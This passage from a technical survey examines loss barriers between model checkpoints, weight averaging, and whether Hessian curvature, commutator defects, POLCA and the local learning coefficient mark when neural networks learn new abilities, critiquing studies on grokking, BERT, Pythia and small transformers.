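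This success is only limited evidence about barriers, for two reasons. First, the copies have little time to move apart between averages. In the classifiers that Singh, Adilova and colleagues forked, the barrier took 10 to 20 passes through the data to appear. Second, training continues after each average and can repair moderate damage, so averaging could repeatedly raise the loss a little and the final model might still be good.

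A good average doesn't rule out a barrier elsewhere on the line, either. Take the one-weight loss

$$L(\theta)=\theta^2(\theta^2-1)^2 ,$$

with checkpoints at $\theta=-1$ and $\theta=1$. Both have a loss of zero, and so does their average at $\theta=0$. But the loss rises to 0.15 on either side, near $\theta=\pm0.58$. With three or more models the average does not even lie on the line between any two of them, so a good result gives no direct reading of the pairwise barriers.

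If averaging the weights of several checkpoints doesn't improve on the individual checkpoints, that is weak evidence of a barrier between them. Early in pretraining, older checkpoints are worse, so an average of two can be worse than the later one even if the loss falls steadily along the straight line between them.

Averaging models' weights helps most when the models fluctuate around the same valley floor. If the loss is quadratic there and the models' displacements are independent, averaging $n$ models cuts the extra loss from these fluctuations to $1/n$. For example, if three models each have 0.03 nats of extra loss, their average has 0.01. An average that clearly improves on its members is stronger evidence that they share a basin than one that only matches them.

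### Continued pretraining

A loss barrier can appear when developers pretrain a finished base model further on specialized text. According to Yao and colleagues, linear connections typically appear when models share an early part of their training or when someone aligns their weights. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B share all of the base model's pretraining, yet *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that the loss rose by 6.73 nats along the path from the code model to the base and by 7.75 nats along the path from the mathematics model. These barriers suggest that early training does not fix the basin permanently. Four models with ordinary post-training showed no rise.

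The weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter code and mathematics models had also moved much further from those of their base model. Their cosine similarity to the base was about 0.70 for code and 0.53 for mathematics, while the Qwen2.5-7B base model and its post-trained version had an average similarity above 0.99 in each block of layers.

These rises probably don't cleanly measure a barrier between two complete models. The study measured each rise from the loss of the specialized or post-trained model, not from the endpoint with the higher loss. It also describes the full scan as blending all the transformer blocks together, which appears to leave the specialized model's embeddings and output layer unchanged. If so, the base model's end of the line is a hybrid of the base model's blocks and the specialized model's embeddings and output layer.

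The results for Llama-3.2-1B support this reading. The loss rose from 3.22 nats at the post-trained end to 5.91 at the base end, a perplexity of about 370, which is implausibly high for a working base model on the Wikipedia text used in the test. The study also describes the loss for the code and mathematics models as rising from the specialized model to the base. These rises may therefore reflect model parts that no longer fit together rather than a loss barrier between two good models.

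Tests on single blocks showed the same pattern. Moving only the first block of the code model toward its base version raised the loss by up to 9.09 nats, more than moving all the blocks together. In the mathematics model, moving the first block alone raised the loss by 6.52 nats. Of the 28 blocks in each model, 27 in the code model and 10 in the mathematics model raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats. In the four families with ordinary post-training, no block raised it by more than 0.0062 nats.

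Continued pretraining had clearly changed the models enough that their blocks were no longer interchangeable. A barrier between the complete models is plausible but not yet established. A scan that blends every weight, including the embeddings, and compares the peak loss with the losses at both ends would show whether one exists. Such a barrier would not contradict the image-classifier results, because copies that are stable under the original training can still develop a barrier between them when one gets a very different task. A fork test keeps the kind of data and the learning-rate schedule the same for both copies, whereas continued pretraining changes the data and often raises the learning rate again.

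### The odd Pythia-1B checkpoint

Step 116,000 of Pythia-1B looks like a break late in an otherwise ordinary run. He and colleagues took the model's internal states from one checkpoint and decoded them with the output layers of others:

| Internal states from | Loss with output layer from step 102,000 | From step 116,000 | From step 130,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 47,000 | 2.50 nats | 5.55 | 2.95 |
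| Step 143,000 | 1.93 | 4.06 | 1.78 |

The loss more than doubled with the output layer from step 116,000 and mostly or fully recovered with the output layer from the next checkpoint. Pythia-160M showed no such jump.

Blending output weights also failed near this checkpoint. He and colleagues estimated the output weights at step 113,000 by blending those from steps 102,000 and 116,000, with about 80% of the blend coming from step 116,000. The estimate explained only 36% of the variance in the true weights. They also represented the output weights as combinations of learned features. This method was accurate at six steps between 10,000 and 93,000, and noticeably worse only at 113,000 and 123,000, on either side of the odd checkpoint.

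These tests moved or blended only the output layer, so none of these results is a loss barrier. The scaling factors in the last normalization layer can offset changes in the output weights and leave the model's own predictions the same, so an output layer can fail with another checkpoint's internal states and still work with its own. The internal states in this test came from eight checkpoints, which did not include step 116,000.

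The first check is the ordinary loss of the released step-116,000 model. If it is normal, the output layer probably just uses a different scale. If it is high, either the saved file is faulty or training briefly went wrong. A barrier scan directly from step 102,000 to step 130,000 would then help. If it finds no barrier, the run probably continued in the same basin, and the problem is limited to one checkpoint. Until someone has done these checks, a spike in sharpness or in a loss barrier at step 116,000 should not count as evidence of a training phase.

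## Do curvature and barrier signals mark the moments when a model learns something new?

In small models, curvature and barriers sometimes change when the model learns something new. The largest Hessian eigenvalue can jump as a model solves a task, and the barriers between copies of a model can vanish long before its test accuracy improves. But measures related to curvature also jump in models that never learn the skill, and the loss curve often shows the same moment with almost no extra computation. Two less direct approaches have been more informative. One uses curvature to choose directions along which to follow the loss of single examples, and the other estimates how many directions in weight space affect the loss.

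### Requirements for a marker

A marker of learning should change when an ability changes, stay steady otherwise, and provide information that the loss curve and training schedule don't. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. When the loss drops steeply, the gradients, weights and curvature all change together, so any of them would appear to mark the event. Sharpness also rises as the learning rate decays, so its rise coincides with anything the model learns during that period.

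A marker is useful alongside the loss curve if it gives earlier warning or reveals a change that the average loss hides. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) argues that early warning would be useful because, when a model has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, its loss and accuracy look the same whether it is about to generalize or never will.

Testing a marker requires an ability that appears at a known time, as well as runs in which the ability never appears, to check for false positives. Abilities that appear at a known time are rare in full-size language models. One example is the jump in school mathematics during OLMo 2 7B's mid-training, which critical sharpness did not detect. Most other tests use small models and artificial tasks.

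### A task with one sudden transition

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) built a task with a single, clearly visible transition. Each six-character string has $K$ possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is right. A model that ignores the selector can only guess among the $K$ answers, which gives a loss of $\ln K$, or 3.0 nats for $K=20$. A transformer with about 600,000 weights reached this loss within a few hundred steps and stayed there for thousands before its loss dropped to almost zero.

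With $K=20$, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 2.8 on the plateau and jumped to between 30 and 80 at the transition. The eigenvalue therefore rose when the model gained the new ability, but the loss fell by 3 nats at the same time, so the loss alone would be enough to find the transition.

Part of the jump in curvature would probably occur in any model that abruptly becomes confident. On the plateau, each of the 20 candidates has a probability of about 0.05. When the right answer's probability passes one half, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs is about five times its plateau value. The rest of the jump, a further factor of two to six, must come from changes inside the network.

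A simple behavioral test gave earlier warning than the Hessian eigenvalues, whose reported jump came only at the transition. Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples and measured how much the loss rose. For $K=20$, shuffling had begun to raise the loss by step 2,750, while the loss on unshuffled examples did not fall until about step 8,700. Across tasks, the lead averaged about half of the wait before the loss fell.

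The eigenvalue can be interpreted only against a baseline from the same run. Its plateau value was 9.8 for $K=3$ and 0.95 for $K=36$, so a value of 9 would be ordinary for $K=3$ but nearly ten times the plateau for $K=36$. Most of these results also come from a single random start per setting.

The smallest eigenvalue rose from about −0.005 on the plateau to +0.0001 after the transition. Sahasrabudhe interprets this as a move from a saddle, where the loss still curves downward in some direction, to the first true minimum of the run. The negative value is good evidence of a saddle, but the positive value does not prove there is a minimum, because a solver that has not converged overestimates the smallest eigenvalue.

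The measurements used 50 steps of power iteration, which is probably too few to converge. If the eigenvalues were shifted by 2.8 in the usual way, each step would amplify the target direction only 0.18% more than a direction with zero curvature, or about 9% more over all 50 steps. In ordinary pretraining, the smallest eigenvalue generally stays negative, so a change in its sign is unlikely to be a practical marker of new learning.

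### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes good at them. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, such as $a+b$ and $a^2+b^2$. The transformers grokked four of the operations, after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average, and never grokked the other two.

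Instead of computing the Hessian, Xu measured how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. Let $\theta_{AB}$ be the weights after a step on mini-batch $A$ and then one on $B$, and $\theta_{BA}$ the weights after the opposite order. Xu's measure, the commutator defect, is

$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}\approx\frac{\lVert H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert},$$

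where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian on each mini-batch. If the loss had no curvature, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero.

At a learning rate of 0.001, the defect began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90% in all 12 runs that grokked. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two operations that never generalized. It rose much higher when grokking followed, but a threshold chosen from these runs would need testing on new ones. In slow runs at a learning rate of 0.00003, the growth started within the first 5% of the time to generalization, too early to indicate much about when the model would improve.

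Xu's interventions suggest that the defect accompanies grokking without causing it. The weights moved mostly along a few directions. Blocking the gradient outside those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the defect had no effect.

The defect also depends on the size of the gradients, so it isn't a pure measure of curvature. Each term in the numerator of the approximate formula contains one gradient and the denominator contains two, so halving both gradients with the Hessians unchanged doubles the defect. Gradients can become small once a network fits its training examples, which is when grokking begins. Plotting the gradient length next to the defect would show how much gradient size contributes.

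In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) saved a network's full training state at many points on the plateau, made copies, and briefly raised or lowered each copy's weight decay. They then trained each copy until it reached 95% test accuracy and measured the test-loss barrier between it and the undisturbed network at the same accuracy. The experiments covered three tasks, 70 original runs and 239,260 disturbed copies.

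In the most detailed example, the network fitted its training examples by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,625. Early disturbances led to solutions on the other side of a loss barrier. For disturbances after about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, the barriers quickly fell toward zero, although test accuracy was still at chance. Later disturbances still changed when the network generalized. Raising weight decay made it generalize sooner, and lowering it made it generalize later.

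The barrier therefore shows when the region of the final solution becomes fixed, thousands of epochs before the ability appears. Neither the loss nor the accuracy shows this, but the barrier isn't an early warning in practice because measuring it requires copies that have already generalized. Lin and Wang also analyzed only runs with a clear plateau and a sharp improvement, so a false-alarm rate can't be estimated from their results.

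The timing also depended on the task and the type of regularization. In modular addition, the barriers were low well before the copies responded to weight decay in an orderly way. In another experiment, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the test-loss barrier was close to zero for most of the plateau, but the training-loss barrier still fell late, so anyone using only the test loss would have missed the change.

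### Grammar in a masked language model

BERT is a masked language model, trained on ordinary text to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained it from three random starts and found a steep drop in loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. During this drop, some attention heads first began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Then the model abruptly improved on BLiMP, a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones.

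To date each event, they looked for the sharpest bend in a curve $f$:

$$\operatorname{break}(f)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

The formula compares the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the last $\Delta$ steps. The breaks remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they plotted the results against how far the weights had moved instead of the step number. So neither a pass-or-fail score nor a burst of unusually long steps explains them.

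They also tested whether the improvement on BLiMP depended on the attention pattern. When they penalized attention to grammatically related words, the pattern did not form and the improvement never came. Comparing models after training would have missed this connection, because the strength of the pattern did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 finished BERT models.

The evidence about the loss landscape is weaker. Between the two events, Chen and colleagues found a sharp rise in their estimate of the Fisher information, which here is the squared length of the loss gradient and so measures slope, not curvature. In plain gradient descent, each step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times this squared length, so a steep drop in loss almost guarantees a high value. BERT was trained with an Adam variant, for which the connection is looser, but the rise still adds little information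 beyond the loss curve. Measuring attention and grammar separately added more, because it split one drop in loss into two events.

### Hidden breakthroughs

An average loss can also hide sudden improvements completely. Suppose that half of the test examples need one skill and half need another:

| Step | Loss of group A | Loss of group B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
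| 3,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each group's loss falls by 2 nats in a single interval, but the average loss falls steadily by 1 nat per interval. At step 2,000, the quantity inside the break formula is 2 for group A and 0 for the average.

With known groups, separate loss curves are enough. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, wanted to find the groups automatically, including cases where one example needs several skills. Their method, POLCA, works as follows:

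1. At each of a series of checkpoints, find the top eigenvector of the Hessian that is perpendicular to the directions already collected, and add it to the collection.
2. For each example and each interval between checkpoints, estimate how much the weights' movement along each direction changed that example's loss.
3. Add up these changes over time, which gives every example one loss curve per direction.
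4. Drop directions along which the average loss rises, since these mostly reflect oscillation, and drop examples whose own loss rises along a direction.
5. For each remaining direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The toy loss $50x^2+0.5y^2$ shows the second step. Suppose the weights move from $x=0.1$, $y=1$ to $x=0$, $y=0.9$, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.405. The slope along $x$ is 10, so the slope alone gives a change of $10\times(-0.1)=-1$. The curvature adds $\tfrac12\times100\times0.1^2=0.5$, which leaves −0.5. The same calculation along $y$ gives −0.095, and the two add up to the true change of −0.595. For single examples, POLCA approximates the curvature term to avoid computing a Hessian for each one.

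Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers, focusing on the skill of carrying a 1 to the next digit. When they grouped the answer tokens by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group, about what chance would give. When they used POLCA instead, carries made up 97% of the purest group.

With random directions in place of Hessian eigenvectors, the purest group still contained 90% carries, so most of the gain came from splitting each example's loss by direction, not from curvature. The eigenvectors helped more with detecting late changes. With eigenvectors, 36% of the groups had breaks after step 1,000, when the average loss had leveled off, compared with 3% with random directions.

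Part of that 36% may depend on how the break formula was applied. The formula finds the start of a rise in accuracy, but if applied unchanged to a falling loss, it finds the end of the drop, where the curve flattens. An improvement that began before step 1,000 and finished after it could then count as hidden. This would affect both kinds of direction, so it doesn't explain the large gap between them.

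The second test used a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as words that follow a comma. Some groups improved suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the descriptions by hand, and each direction left out more than half of the tokens on average, so these results are more useful for suggesting which skills the model learned than for proving when it learned them.

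POLCA uses curvature to choose directions, then identifies when the model learns something new from changes in the loss along each one. It could detect these moments even if the eigenvalues stayed constant. The method needs closely spaced checkpoints, and Kangaslahti and colleagues saved theirs every 5 to 200 steps. Pythia's 1,000-step gaps would probably be too long early in training, when a quadratic approximation may hold for only a few hundred steps.

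### The local learning coefficient

The largest eigenvalue describes one direction and ignores all the nearly flat ones. The local learning coefficient, a quantity from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, describes how many directions matter and how strongly. Around a minimum, take all the weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. (In this subsection, $\lambda$ is not an eigenvalue.)

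Four losses with two weights show the difference from curvature:

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum | Local learning coefficient | Volume left when $\epsilon$ falls to 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50x^2+0.5y^2$ | 100 and 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| $x^2+y^2$ | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1/16 |
| $x^2+y^4$ | 2 and 0 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| $x^2$ | 2 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each direction with positive curvature at the minimum adds ½ to the coefficient, however steep it is, so the top two losses have the same coefficient even though one is fifty times sharper. The bottom two have identical Hessians at the minimum, but their coefficients differ because the second weight affects the loss in $x^2+y^4$ and not in $x^2$. A model that starts to use previously idle weights could therefore raise its coefficient without changing its sharpness.

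Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient by sampling. They started at a checkpoint $w^*$ and took many small gradient steps with added random noise, while a pull of strength $\gamma$ kept the weights nearby. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss during sampling}-\text{loss at }w^*\big),$$

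where $n\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds back the noise. If many directions are flat, the noise can move the weights a long way without raising the loss, and the estimate is low.

The estimate isn't as independent of curvature as the exact coefficient. For a direction with curvature $h$ in a quadratic loss, sampling gives an average squared displacement of $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, so the direction adds

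$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. It approaches the full ½ only if $h$ is much larger than $\gamma/(n\beta)$. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues give for their main language model, $\gamma=100$ and $n\beta\approx21.7$, that threshold is about 4.6. Below the threshold, the contribution is nearly proportional to the curvature. In practice, the estimate then resembles the sum of all the eigenvalues, with a cap on the largest ones.

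The estimate is still very different from sharpness. Doubling the top eigenvalue from 100 to 200 adds only 0.01 to the estimate. Raising the curvature in a million directions from zero to 0.001 adds about 110 and might leave the top eigenvalue unchanged.

The language model had two layers and about 3 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed its coefficient curve and placed a boundary wherever the curve leveled off, which gave five stages:

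| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains "Ms. Okafor" and later another "Ms.", the head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. It relies on the previous-token heads from the stage before. Together, these heads let the model pick up patterns from its input text.

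The order makes sense, and other random starts gave similar stages. But the five stages cover the whole run, so any ability must appear during one of them. A change in the model that coincides with a stage boundary is stronger evidence. The best match is at about step 900, when the model's predictions were closest to simple two-token statistics, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible loss for such predictions. The match for induction heads is less close, because the heads involved had already begun to work together in the second stage. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, although the model was developing new mechanisms, and Hoogland and colleagues do not have a full explanation.

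They report that Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries, but they made this comparison on a smaller transformer that learned linear regression. The practical estimate is close to a capped sum of Hessian eigenvalues, so comparing it with Hessian statistics on the language model would also be worthwhile. Sampling all checkpoints of the 3-million-weight model took about 200 GPU hours, though a version with fewer repetitions took about 2 hours per run on other hardware.

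The theory also defines the coefficient only at minima, and most pretraining checkpoints are not minima. If the sampler is pulled too weakly toward the checkpoint, it can drift to weights with a lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by strengthening the pull, but this also raises the threshold below which curvature affects the result.

### Transitions in generated words

Some studies look for phases in the text that a model generates. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict single characters of Shakespeare. At each checkpoint, they generated text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Several measures changed together between steps 230 and 250 in all five runs, while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correct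 words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

Hong and Hong's main statistic divides the generated text into windows of 21 words, counts the correct words in each window, and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the standard model of independent random events. During training, the ratio for correct words fell below 1, while the same ratio for incorrect words rose toward 1. Hong and Hong interpret this as a change from random to structured word use.

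A simpler explanation is that more of the words became correct. If each word is correct independently with probability $p$, the number of correct words in a window of fixed length follows a binomial distribution. The ratio of variance to mean is then $1-p$ for correct words and $p$ for incorrect ones. As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones, even with no structure in the order of the words. Several of the measures that changed together are therefore not independent evidence.

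Counting whole words can also exaggerate gradual progress. If the chance of getting each character right rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of completing a four-letter word rises from 13% to 66%. This doesn't rule out a real transition, and a brief reversal in the statistics around step 250 remains unexplained. Because the study did not measure curvature, it provides no evidence that a marker works, but the possible transition could be used to test one.

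### False alarms and the choice of change points

At the edge of stability, growing oscillations can make both sharpness and loss spike without the model gaining any new ability. Changes in the training text or the batch size can also change these curves. Plotting the learning rate, batch size and data mix next to them makes these cases easier to recognize.

A single measurement can also mislead. Song and colleagues used 19 checkpoints to locate the early change in Pythia-1.4B's internal representations. The untrained model at step 0 looked like a trained one when judged only by where its representations lay on their map. They used a second quantity, which describes how strongly one layer's change carries over to the next, to recognize it as untrained.

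Checkpoints that are too far apart can hide the order of events or the events themselves. The public checkpoints of five other BERT runs were too sparse for Chen and colleagues to see the sudden rise in grammatical attention. In the model Hoogland and colleagues studied, the previous-token stage lasted only 2,000 steps, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would give two or three measurements of it.

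The method for detecting a change point can matter as much as the data. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model on 100 million words and tested it on the 67 categories of BLiMP. They used two methods to date the step at which the model began to treat acceptable and unacceptable sentences differently:

| Pattern of preference | Categories | Average step, CUSUM | Average step, ruptures |
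|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from early on | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong at first, correct later | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong throughout | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For the categories that the model learned late, the two methods differ by more than 13,000 steps in a run of 30,800. CUSUM chooses the split with the largest difference between the averages before and after it. This version gives a segment of two or three checkpoints as much weight as a long one, so a few noisy values near either end of the run can decide the result. Many of the CUSUM dates are at step 350 or between 28,000 and 30,000. The checkpoints were also denser early in training, which gives early steps more weight in both methods.

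Change points in a signal can easily coincide with new abilities by chance. Suppose a signal measured at 154 checkpoints has five well-separated change points, and an ability counts as a match if it appears within five checkpoints of one. The matching windows cover 55 checkpoints, so an ability that appears at a random checkpoint has a 36% chance of matching. With three unrelated abilities, the chance of at least one match is 73%. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the detection method and window width before they look at the abilities. They can also run the same method on the loss curve to see whether its change points match just as often.
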